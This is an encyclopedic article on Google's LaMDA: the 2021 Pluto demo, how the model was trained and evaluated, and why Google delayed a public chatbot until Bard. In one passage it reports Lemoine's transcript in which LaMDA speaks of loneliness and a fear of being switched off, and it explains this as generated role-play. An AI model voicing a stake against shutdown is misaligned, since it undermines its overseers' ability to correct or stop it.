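# Sundar Pichai's 2021 LaMDA demonstration and Google's delay in releasing a chatbot

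## The Pluto conversation at Google I/O 2021 and how LaMDA worked

LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, is a family of conversational AI models that Google developed at the start of the 2020s. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, introduced it on 18 May 2021 in his keynote at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. The audience heard LaMDA answer questions as if it were the dwarf planet Pluto. Google did not let the public use such a chatbot until it opened Bard in March 2023, almost four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Why Google waited, and whether it was right to, depends partly on what it had in 2021, and the keynote alone is a poor guide to that.

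### The keynote

Pichai presented LaMDA as an "open domain" model, one that could converse on any topic. Chatbots of the time mostly followed narrow, preprogrammed paths. He told the audience that LaMDA had no predefined responses and that its facts about Pluto were learned from training data rather than programmed in, according to CRN's *CEO Sundar Pichai's 11 Top Remarks At Google I/O 2021* (2021). The written version of the speech (Google, 2021) gave the example of a student who asks about Pluto and then about how to make a good paper airplane, which the same model could discuss without being retrained.

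He then played two conversations. In the first, LaMDA spoke as Pluto, answering a question about what a visitor would see and bringing up New Horizons, the probe that flew past in 2015. Trusted Reviews' *Google LaMDA lets you converse with a paper airplane* quotes it describing itself as "not just a random ice ball" and, when the human speaker called it beautiful, replying that it did not get "the recognition I deserve". The second conversation, with LaMDA as a paper airplane, covered what flying is like, how to make a plane that travels farther, and the record distance for a throw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google shows off advances in conversational AI, search and TPU chips* (2021). GearBrain reported that the plane's worst flight had ended in a puddle. The plane also called the questioner "my good friend", one of the details behind The Next Web's headline, *Google’s new AI can have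 eerily human-like conversations* (2021).

Pichai said LaMDA was "still early research" and did not get everything right. Some replies were nonsense, such as Pluto doing flips or playing fetch with its favourite ball, the moon. Others failed to keep the conversation going. He said Google looked forward to putting better conversational features into Google Assistant (its voice assistant), Search and Workspace (its office software). It was also exploring how to offer LaMDA's capabilities to developers and business customers. He gave no dates and did not mention a stand-alone chatbot.

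Some outlets treated the demonstration as a product announcement anyway. Trusted Reviews wrote that the technology would let Assistant users converse with planets, and in *Google LaMDA takes Google Assistant to the next level* (2021), Tom's Guide expected users to benefit soon. 9to5Google was more careful, noting that LaMDA was not live in any product.

Pichai also promised that LaMDA would meet Google's standards on fairness, accuracy, safety and privacy, and that its development would follow the AI Principles he had announced in 2018. The Next Web reported that this did not impress Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist who had left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

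Neither conversation was live. Researchers prepared both examples only days before the conference, after a last-minute demonstration to Pichai, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023), which cites unnamed people briefed on the matter. Viewers therefore saw two conversations Google had chosen and could not know how many others the researchers had discarded.

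### From predicting text to holding a conversation

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. LaMDA was based on the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that OpenAI's GPT-3 also used. Eli Collins, a vice president for product management, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, wrote *LaMDA*, the Google blog post that accompanied the keynote (BigDATAwire, 2021). They explained that a Transformer reads many words at once and weighs how they relate to one another before predicting the next. They wrote that LaMDA, unlike most language models, had trained on dialogue.

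*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), published eight months later, described models of three sizes. The largest had 137 billion parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The training text contained 1.56 trillion words, nearly forty times as many as Google had used for Meena, the earlier chatbot from which LaMDA grew. Half was dialogue from public forums, and the rest included Wikipedia, other web pages and programming sites. Over 90% of the text was in English. Training the largest model took almost 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own AI chips.

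A model at this stage imitates its sources, including rude and mistaken ones. When a tester asked the untuned model, which was playing Mount Everest, how tall it was, it replied that it was the highest peak on Earth and that the tester was "probably not worthy of such information yet".

The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how it behaves. For LaMDA, Google paid crowdworkers to converse with the model and other crowdworkers to label its replies. Agüera y Arcas (2022), a researcher at Google, gives the example of a prompt asking for the model's favourite island. A reply that calls this a tough question and then picks Hawaii gets positive feedback because it makes sense and fits the question. "I don't know" gets negative feedback because, although it makes sense, it would fit almost any question. He adds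 that LaMDA has never set foot on an island and can hardly have a favourite. The labels reward a reply for being apt, whether or not it is true.

LaMDA used human ratings mainly to filter responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI used for ChatGPT, instead turns ratings into a reward signal and trains the model itself towards answers that people rate highly. Thoppilan and colleagues describe no such step for LaMDA.

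### How LaMDA chose a reply

The sieve worked as follows. The model first wrote several candidate replies to the conversation so far. It then scored each of them, because Google had fine-tuned the same network to predict how crowdworkers would rate a reply as well as to write one. Candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold dropped out. The system ranked the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

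where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that raters would apply that label, and sent the user the top one.

LaMDA's formula gives sensibleness triple weight, so it can rank a dull but sensible response above a livelier one that is less likely to make sense. In an invented example, the dull response has probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.10 for sensibleness, specificity and interestingness, and the livelier one has 0.60, 0.70 and 0.40. Simple addition would favour the livelier response by 1.70 to 1.35, but LaMDA's formula favours the dull one by 3.25 to 2.90.

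Google used the same classifiers to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the training data, kept the 800,000 that scored well, and fine-tuned the model to write replies like those.

A sensible and specific reply can still be false, so Thoppilan and colleagues gave LaMDA access to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and fine-tuned it on examples in which crowdworkers had looked up its claims and corrected them. The model learned to draft a reply, write a search query about the draft, read the result, and then either search again or rewrite. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is almost impossible, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. Two searches found nothing to support the claim. LaMDA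 left it out of the final reply and instead mentioned, with a link, that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture.

The model demonstrated in May 2021 may have lacked some of this. At the time, Google reported fine-tuning only for sensibleness and specificity, and said it was still investigating factual accuracy.

### Why it could speak as Pluto

The role-play needed very little preparation. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and in a chatbot that text is the conversation so far. If the model's first line in the conversation introduces it as a mountain, the most likely continuation is for it to keep speaking as a mountain. Thoppilan and colleagues demonstrated this with a single fixed greeting, "Hi, I'm Mount Everest. What would you like to know about me?", and with a similar one for a Weddell seal. They did not publish the set-up for Pluto,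 but it presumably worked the same way.

Their test of the Everest role comes closest to measuring what the keynote demonstrated. Crowdworkers talked to the character, and others then judged whether each reply suited the role and whether it was helpful, meaning both correct and useful. The fully fine-tuned model stayed in role in 91% of its replies, and 65% were helpful. Without fine-tuning, the figures were 85% and 18%. The greeting alone was therefore enough to keep the model mostly in role, and fine-tuning mainly made its replies more helpful. About 30% of the fine-tuned character's replies still contained facts that the raters could not trace to a known source. It also occasionally referred to Everest in the third person, probably because its training text consists of people talking as people. In *LaMDA*, a summary for Google's research blog, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) showed a sample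 of the Everest conversation and labelled it "cherry-picked, but real".

### What Google measured

*Quality*, one of the paper's three main measures, is the average of scores for sensibleness (the reply makes sense and does not contradict anything said earlier), specificity (it would not fit another conversation equally well) and interestingness (it is witty, insightful or likely to arouse curiosity). Five crowdworkers judged each reply, and a label counted if at least three applied it.

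*Safety* is the share of replies that break none of the rules Google derived from its AI Principles. The rules forbid, among other things, medical and financial advice, slurs and stereotypes, conspiracy theories, and support for a political candidate. A reply passed if, for each rule, at least two of three crowdworkers found no violation.

*Groundedness* is measured only on replies that make claims about the outside world. It is the share of those replies whose claims are supported by authoritative sources. *Informativeness* is the number of supported replies divided by all replies. Suppose a model gives 100 replies, 60 of them make claims about the world, and sources support 45 of those. Groundedness is then 45/60, or 75%, and informativeness is 45/100, or 45%. Informativeness is included to catch evasion, since a model that made claims in only 20 of its 100 replies and had support for 15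 would also score 75% on groundedness, but only 15% on informativeness.

Claims a model makes about an invented persona do not count toward groundedness, so the measure would cover Pluto's mention of New Horizons but not its complaint about recognition. "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" acknowledges that a grounded claim can still be false, because its source can be wrong.

### The scores

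The results below, from the paper's appendix, are the percentages of replies that passed each test. They are of historical interest because they show what Google knew about its chatbot in the year before ChatGPT's release.

| Measure | 2 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | 137 billion, no fine-tuning | 137 billion, fine-tuned for quality and safety | 137 billion, also fine-tuned to use search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
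| Sensibleness | 76.6 | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specificity | 46.5 | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interestingness | 10.8 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safety | 84.8 | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Groundedness | 45.0 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |
| Informativeness | 29.2 | 41.3 | 50.5 | 62.3 |

Between the smallest and largest untuned LaMDA models, average quality rose by 4.0 points, safety by 3.2 and groundedness by 12.9. Thoppilan and colleagues summarise the effect of size as an improvement in quality, with less improvement in safety and factual grounding, but groundedness improved the most and safety only slightly less than quality. Their results section describes the data more accurately, reporting that groundedness improved with size, perhaps because larger models memorise more uncommon facts, while safety barely improved. The numbers do support the narrower claim that size alone left both safety and groundedness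 far below the human level.

Fine-tuning helped more than increasing the model's size, especially on safety. The smallest model scored 93.8% on safety after fine-tuning, compared with 88.0% for an untuned model almost seventy times its size. About ten of the fifteen points the largest model gained in groundedness came from the quality and safety stage of fine-tuning, before it learned to use search.

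For the human comparison, crowdworkers with access to search tools wrote their own replies to samples of the same test conversations. The fully fine-tuned LaMDA came close to them on several measures and beat them on interestingness. "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" cautions that this may be a weak baseline, since the workers had little training and no incentive to write interesting replies. LaMDA was still well behind them on safety and groundedness. Its replies were more informative than those of crowdworkers without search tools, but much less informative than those of crowdworkers who had them.

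The 95.2% safety score came from a test that used provocative prompts, so it does not mean that one in twenty ordinary replies was unsafe. Cheng and Thoppilan note that Google designed both the safety and the groundedness sets to be especially difficult. Still, more than a quarter of the factual replies in the groundedness test lacked support, a serious shortfall for a company whose main business was answering questions.

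Nobody could have learned any of this from the keynote. If each factual reply had a 73.2% chance of being grounded, independently of the others, five in a row would all be grounded about one time in five (0.732⁵ ≈ 0.21). A team that recorded ten such conversations could therefore expect about two with no ungrounded replies. Safety is even harder to judge from a recording, because the person talking to Pluto was not trying to provoke unsafe replies. In his remark about flips and fetch, Pichai told the audience that failures happened, but not how often.

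### The raters and the limits

The safety data came from conversations held by a fairly narrow group of Google employees and crowdworkers, all in the United States. Of those who answered a demographic survey, 56% were aged 25 to 34 and about nine in ten had a college or graduate degree. They talked to a version of LaMDA with no safety filters, sometimes naturally, sometimes on sensitive topics and sometimes to try to make it misbehave. A separate pool of 116 American raters then labelled 48,348 of its replies and found about 14% unsafe.

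Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their safety work. Their testers were good at finding common problems but poor at finding rare ones, which could be severe in a system that millions might use. The safety score combines many different harms into one number and does not distinguish mild lapses from grave ones. It also misses slow effects, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot, and subtle bias, such as a model that seldom refers to women as chief executives. The safety rules reflect American norms, so the researchers expected to need further work before applying them elsewhere. They also worried that people might mistake such a system for a human or use it to impersonate a real person.

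Progress on factual accuracy was limited to simple questions. In one sample conversation, a user asked when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon. LaMDA correctly answered that he never did and held to this when the user pressed, but a few lines later it stated that he had brought back moon rocks. The authors called their work a recipe for making "LaMDAs", which might eventually lead to production-ready versions for specific applications.

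## From Meena to AI Test Kitchen: what Google withheld and what it released

Google declined to let the public try Meena, LaMDA's predecessor, almost sixteen months before Pichai introduced LaMDA. It turned down further requests in 2020 and 2021. When it let outsiders use LaMDA in August 2022, it offered three small demonstrations, one of which was limited to conversation about dogs. Google usually explained these decisions in a few sentences of a blog post. Most of the detail comes from the Wall Street Journal's account, published in Fox Business, and from former employees, some of whom had fallen out with the company over the chatbot.

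### Meena

Google presented Meena in January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained for 30 days on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. To compare Meena with other chatbots, the researchers had people hold about a hundred or more conversations with each one. Crowdworkers then rated the replies for sensibleness and specificity, as they later did for LaMDA. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for people talking to one another and 56% for its closest rivals, Mitsuku and Cleverbot. Meena could also make jokes, telling one person that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences" and that horses go to "Hayvard".

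These scores, including the 79%, did not measure safety. The researchers did not give anyone an incentive to provoke the chatbot, and a separate classifier filtered out potentially sensitive or toxic replies during the tests.

Google explained why it was withholding Meena in the accompanying blog post, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that because of the challenges of safety and bias, "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". They added that in the coming months Google might publish the model's checkpoint, the file of trained parameters that would let other researchers run it. At the time, Clark (2020) remarked on Google's "different release strategy" in *Import AI 183*, his newsletter on AI research.

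Gaurav Nemade, a co-author of the paper and a product manager on Meena until 2020, told the Journal that the team had asked Google to release the chatbot, even if only in a limited way. The team wanted to follow OpenAI's example with GPT-2, an earlier language model. OpenAI had given a version to researchers but at first kept the program from the public, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. Nemade said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

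This is the best documented of the refusals, since Google's statement at the time and a former insider's account three years later give nearly the same reason. Neither includes a particular bad reply, an error rate or a threshold that Meena missed. Under the AI Principles, tools should be "built and tested for safety", which leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them.

The blog post is also weaker evidence of the team's views than it seems, because its first signatory, the engineer Daniel Adiwardana (better known as Daniel De Freitas), was soon pressing Google to release Meena. He had started it as a side project while working at YouTube.

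### De Freitas and Shazeer

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, joined De Freitas on the project. The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas expected such chatbots to change how people searched the internet and used computers, people who heard them at the time told the Journal. The two men urged Google to give outside researchers access, then to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, and later to release a public demo.

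The Assistant proposal got furthest. From 2020, the pair looked for ways to integrate LaMDA into Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month for tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team ran experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions, according to people familiar with the work, but executives did not release a public demo. At least once, they again said that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

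Assistant was a difficult place to start because it had so many users. If each had received one factual reply a month from LaMDA, and a quarter of those replies had lacked support, about the rate in Google's deliberately hard tests, Assistant would have given out roughly 125 million unsupported replies a month. Ordinary questions might have produced far fewer, but even a tenth of that number would have been a lot for a product people trusted with their appointments. Assistant's scale was no reason to deny access to a few hundred researchers, which De Freitas and Shazeer had also requested.

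When Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas prepared to leave Google, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, that November. Character.AI, released in 2022, lets people create and talk to chatbots that play characters such as Socrates or a psychologist.

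The two men declined to speak to the Journal, so the reports of their frustration and of Pichai's request come from unnamed people. In an interview uploaded to YouTube in January 2023, Shazeer said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Google's spokesman called their work interesting for its time, but said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product safe for daily use, and that Google had to be more thoughtful about releases than smaller companies. Shazeer and the spokesman both thought a startup could launch a chatbot that Google would not, but they differed over whether Google's restraint was a good thing.

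### Tay and the Gebru dispute

Current and former employees told the Journal that years of controversy had made executives wary of public AI demonstrations, which might damage Google's reputation and its search-advertising business. The controversies of late 2020 and 2022 came too late to affect the decision on Meena. Earlier, Google employees had objected to Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract to identify and track potential drone targets with AI. Google dropped the project and promised in 2018 not to use its AI in weapons. The failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, was a much closer precedent for De Freitas's work than this dispute over military AI.

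Microsoft opened Tay to the public in 2016 and had to withdraw it after users goaded it into statements such as support for Adolf Hitler. Some Google employees worried about a repeat while De Freitas's team was still developing Meena in private. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* (2022) attributed the strict limits that companies were placing on image generators and on BlenderBot 3, Facebook's chatbot, to Tay's failure. That failure was especially relevant to Meena because Meena's published tests had not encouraged anyone to attack it.

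The next controversy broke out in December 2020. Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on the risks of large language models. Bender gave a draft to the magazine that published MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). The draft made four main criticisms:

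- Training such models costs a great deal of money and energy, which favours rich organisations, while the effects of climate change fall hardest on marginalised communities.
- The training text is too large for anyone to audit, so racist or sexist language can enter it unnoticed.
- Companies put effort into models that manipulate language well, at the expense of research that might lead to real understanding or to good results from smaller, curated data.
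- The output is fluent enough to fool people, whether someone intends that or not. In 2017 Facebook's translation software rendered a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and he was arrested.

According to Fortune (2020), both sides agree that Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. They disagree about nearly everything after that. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant work on saving energy and reducing bias, and that its authors had given internal reviewers only a day. He said that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned. In a tweet reproduced in Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*, she wrote that she had asked for "simple conditions" and had offered to respond after her holiday. Google cut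 off her email account before she returned.

Other employees doubted Dean's explanation. A group of them said internal reviewers had first approved the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The draft cited 128 works, so Dean needed to give more support for his complaint about missing references. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

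This episode is somewhat at odds with Google's treatment of Meena. In January 2020 Google withheld the chatbot because of concerns about safety and bias, and in December it objected to a paper about many of the same problems. The two positions are consistent if Google thought the problems were serious but Gebru's account of them was one-sided. Google also had a commercial interest, since BERT, one of the language models the draft discussed, already supported Google Search. The company was cautious about open-ended conversation but had been quite willing to use language models for other purposes.

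In May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, and a week later Pichai played the Pluto conversation. The Next Web reported that Gebru was unimpressed by his assurances on fairness and safety, and her paper helps to explain why. General promises did not address the fact that nobody could have audited LaMDA's 1.56 trillion words of training text by hand, or that the demonstration displayed the fluency she and her co-authors had warned about.

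### Blake Lemoine and the release that did not happen

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, joined the work on LaMDA late. He later told Futurism that a safety team had spent part of 2021 working through a long list of concerns to decide whether LaMDA was fit for products. The team brought him in for a quarter to look for bias. He talked to the model and reported anything problematic to the developers, who then retrained the model.

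Some of Google engineer Blake Lemoine's questions to LaMDA were about religion, and he kept asking them out of personal curiosity. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022). In June 2022 he published a transcript in which LaMDA described loneliness and a fear of being switched off. Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. It said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had made such a claim.

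Google fired Lemoine on 22 July, citing violations of its employment and data-security policies and calling his claims "wholly unfounded", according to Cyprus Mail's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022). Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* also quotes a statement that LaMDA had been through "11 distinct reviews".

Most outside experts agreed with Google about sentience. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, compared Lemoine's experience to seeing a face in the moon. The transcript is also what one would expect from the way LaMDA worked. The model had generated complaints about a lack of recognition when playing Pluto, and it would generate talk of loneliness if the conversation led there. Thoppilan and colleagues had warned five months earlier that people might mistake such a system for a human. Lemoine had tested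 LaMDA professionally and still came to believe it was a person, which made that risk harder to dismiss as a problem for naive users. Gebru objected that the debate drew attention away from the harm AI systems could do to people.

Lemoine has also said that his concerns stopped a release, but he has given two accounts. He told the Journal that Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022 and decided against it once his conclusions began to cause controversy internally. He told Futurism that Google was about to release something in the autumn of 2022 and dropped it, partly because of safety concerns he had raised. He may have been describing two separate plans. In its published responses, Google has not confirmed either account and has said only that his concerns lacked merit and that he broke company policy.

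The second version includes a concern that does not depend on LaMDA being sentient. Lemoine says he warned Google that LaMDA had begun to psychoanalyse people, because Google had trained it to help people with their needs and it treated mental health as the most important one. Unlike De Freitas and Shazeer, he defends the delay, saying Google spent two years reducing fabrication and bias in a system it could already have released.

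Pichai was still answering questions about the affair that September. He told a conference audience that LaMDA was not sentient "by any stretch of the imagination" and that anyone who used Google Assistant could see "how broken it is in certain cases". Robison (2022) reported both remarks in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant proves that A.I*.

### AI Test Kitchen

Google's May 2022 announcement was more modest. In his I/O keynote, Pichai (2022) introduced LaMDA 2 and an app called AI Test Kitchen. He said thousands of Google employees had tried LaMDA and that their testing had reduced inaccurate and offensive replies. The model could still produce both, so Google would widen access gradually and consult AI researchers, social scientists and human rights experts. BigDATAwire noted that only employees could use the app at that point.

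Google opened a public waitlist on 25 August. It admitted small groups of Android users in the United States first and planned to release an iPhone version within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Users could choose from three demonstrations.

In *Imagine It*, the user named a place and LaMDA described it. In the keynote, LaMDA described a scene in the Mariana Trench and then suggested follow-up questions. Pichai said it could do the same for a planet made of ice cream.

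*List It* broke a goal into smaller tasks. For someone starting a garden, it suggested picking a style, planting seeds, watering and getting rid of pests, according to *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022).

*Talk About It (Dogs Edition)* was the closest to an ordinary chatbot, as 9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts* (2022) observed. It opened with a question about why dogs love to play fetch. Users could ask whatever they liked, but LaMDA was supposed to steer the conversation back to dogs if they changed the subject. Pichai gave the example of cricket, which he said he would probably bring up.

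Before the launch, Google had product experts attack the model, a practice known as red teaming. Chung (2022), who headed Google's research in Australia, described the results in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*. LaMDA sometimes failed to reply when a prompt contained certain terms, because it could not distinguish harmless uses from hostile ones. It also produced stereotypes based on gender or cultural background. A stricter filter could reduce the stereotypes but make LaMDA fail to reply more often. Google added filters for personal information and for sexual, hateful, violent or illegal content, along with the techniques that kept conversations on topic. Chung wrote that these measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

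Her post, dated 20 October, opened registration to Australians on both Android and iOS. Google (2022) invited New Zealanders to register the same month.

### What a conversation about dogs could teach Google

Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Google said it would use the ratings to improve future products and would not link them to users' accounts. Android Central's *Google's AI Test Kitchen lets you teach its AI better conversational skills* (2022) called the app crowdsourced testing, and for some purposes the narrow design suited that well. It is easier to judge whether a reply is off topic in a conversation limited to dogs than in an open one, where people change the subject all the time. Google could also compare thousands of attempts to move the conversation away from the same subject. Staying on topic had practical uses too, and Pichai gave the example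 of a learning tool that lets people follow their curiosity but stays safely on its subject.

The "untrue" button was less useful, because people can only recognize a false claim if they know the right answer or check. Users would probably have pressed "nice" for a plausible but false claim about a dog's sense of smell. In the tests for the LaMDA paper, by contrast, Google had paid people to look claims up.

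Finding rare failures takes many conversations. If one reply in 10,000 is seriously harmful, a trial of 1,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). Google would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance. A public chatbot that sent ten million replies a day would produce about a thousand such failures daily. Thoppilan and colleagues had already acknowledged that their testers were poor at finding rare problems, and small groups of users from a waitlist could find more of them only slowly.

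More users would not have solved the whole problem, because the design also ruled out many of the conversations in which LaMDA was most likely to fail. A million exchanges about dogs reveal little about how a model handles an election, a medical worry or a user trying to make it praise Hitler, or about whether users will become attached to it. Lemoine's belief grew out of long, wandering conversations about religion and the soul, and the dogs demonstration was designed to steer users away from such topics. Red teams could imitate some of these conversations, but only those they thought to try.

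Google also had no good way to discover what people wanted a chatbot for, because it had chosen the tasks in advance. Someone who needed a cover letter could presumably get a list of steps for writing one from List It, but the app could not record that they would have preferred the letter itself.

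## ChatGPT, "reputational risk" and the decision to launch Bard

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 and let users choose their own tasks. They asked it for poems, parody Bible verses and computer code. By mid-December, Google's leaders were answering questions about ChatGPT at a company-wide meeting. Employees feared that Google had missed an opportunity, since it already had similar technology. CNBC broke the news of the meeting, and 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) and Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* drew on its report.

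Jeff Dean said that the conversational approach "really strikes a need that people seem to have", but that the models "can make stuff up". A model unsure of its facts, he said, might tell a user that elephants lay the largest eggs. Gizmodo reports that he also worried about bias, toxicity and safety, especially in search. Google wanted to move its language models from "under the covers" into products where people would notice them, but Dean thought it "super important we get this right".

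Pichai's reported remarks were less specific. He said Google had to be "bold and responsible" and balance the two. He also said the company had "a lot" planned and 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for the use of AI in conversation and search.

Many retellings merge Pichai's and Dean's answers. Journalists who kept the answers separate credited Dean with the phrase "reputational risk" and with the remark that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Gizmodo attributes the reasoning, though not those words, to both men. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that Pichai has since used the phrase "reputational risk" himself.

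### Why the same mistake would cost Google more

The argument rests on users' trust in Search, which Pichai described the following spring as "where people come because they trust it to get information right". But language models invent facts and present them as fluently as true ones. Fox Business reported that Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, compared the models to a child who feels obliged to answer and so makes up something plausible. People who had used tools built on LaMDA said some of the tools had recommended fictional restaurants.

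Google's scale also added to the risk. Billions of people reach the internet through Google, so a badly behaved chatbot could provoke a backlash large enough to hurt its advertising business, as Fortune (2023) explained when Bard opened. Alphabet took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising. Losing 1% of that through a loss of trust would have cost it about $2.8 billion a year. A startup whose chatbot made the same mistakes might have had almost no revenue to lose.

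The argument about reputational risk depends on damage spreading from the chatbot to Google's other products. Gizmodo asked whether people would still have the same confidence in their search results if LaMDA produced hateful misinformation. That is a good reason to keep a chatbot's answers out of Search, but a weaker reason to withhold a separate app with its own name and a prominent warning, which is roughly what Google launched three months later.

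Dean's list of harms covered false answers, bias and toxic output, most of which can hurt both users and the company. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Pichai gave the example of a parent who asks for the right dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, for a three-year-old. "There's no room to get that wrong," he said. But an error can hurt users without damaging the company's reputation, or the reverse. A parent who never learns that the dose was wrong may have a sick child and still trust Google, while a screenshot of a false answer about elephant eggs would embarrass the company and hurt nobody. A company that thought only of its reputation would therefore give embarrassing errors too much weight relative to dangerous ones.

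Google's executives put more weight on users in public than in their December remarks to employees, which were franker about the company's own interests. James Manyika, its senior vice president of technology and society, told a conference that the technologies carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Search, testified in October 2023 that it had been "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity" (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). He was testifying in an antitrust trial in which the US Justice Department accused Google of holding the technology back to protect its search monopoly, so he had a reason to stress responsibility.

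### The "code red"

Google was already moving away from the caution Dean described. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022), published on 21 December, summarised a New York Times report that Google's leadership had declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release. One executive told the newspaper that the response to such chatbots was make or break for Google.

Pichai later denied having issued a code red, though he said other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* also reports that he confirmed he was pressing teams to move urgently. His denial therefore concerns who used the phrase, and the urgency seems undisputed. Quartz reports that Google gave its AI team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, and that Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of the chatbot,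 described the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast". Victor's *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* reports that managers urged employees to work at "Bard speed".

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, gives the most detailed account of how the standards changed. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents. It reported that in December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles and said that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but Gennai said that fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might not need 99%, and that "80,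 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch.

Bloomberg does not explain how Google calculated these scores. If they were pass rates, going from 99% to 85% would allow 15 failures per 100 tests instead of 1.

### The announcement and the telescope

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, called it an experimental service that ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA. The smaller model needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback. "Trusted testers" outside Google would try it first, and the public would get access "in the coming weeks".

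Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* described the launch as sudden and noted that earlier reports had pointed to May. Pichai told employees in March that news could leak once Google had decided to use outside testers, so it needed to present Bard on its own terms. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reports that Reid, testifying at the antitrust trial, rejected a government lawyer's suggestion that Google had rushed. Verdict quotes her as adding that the technology "makes mistakes" and that "we've been hesitant to put it forward" for that reason.

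The advertisement included one of Bard's mistakes. Asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope might interest a nine-year-old, Bard replied that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken such pictures in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error shortly before a Google presentation on 8 February. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day and that the company lost $100 billion in market value.

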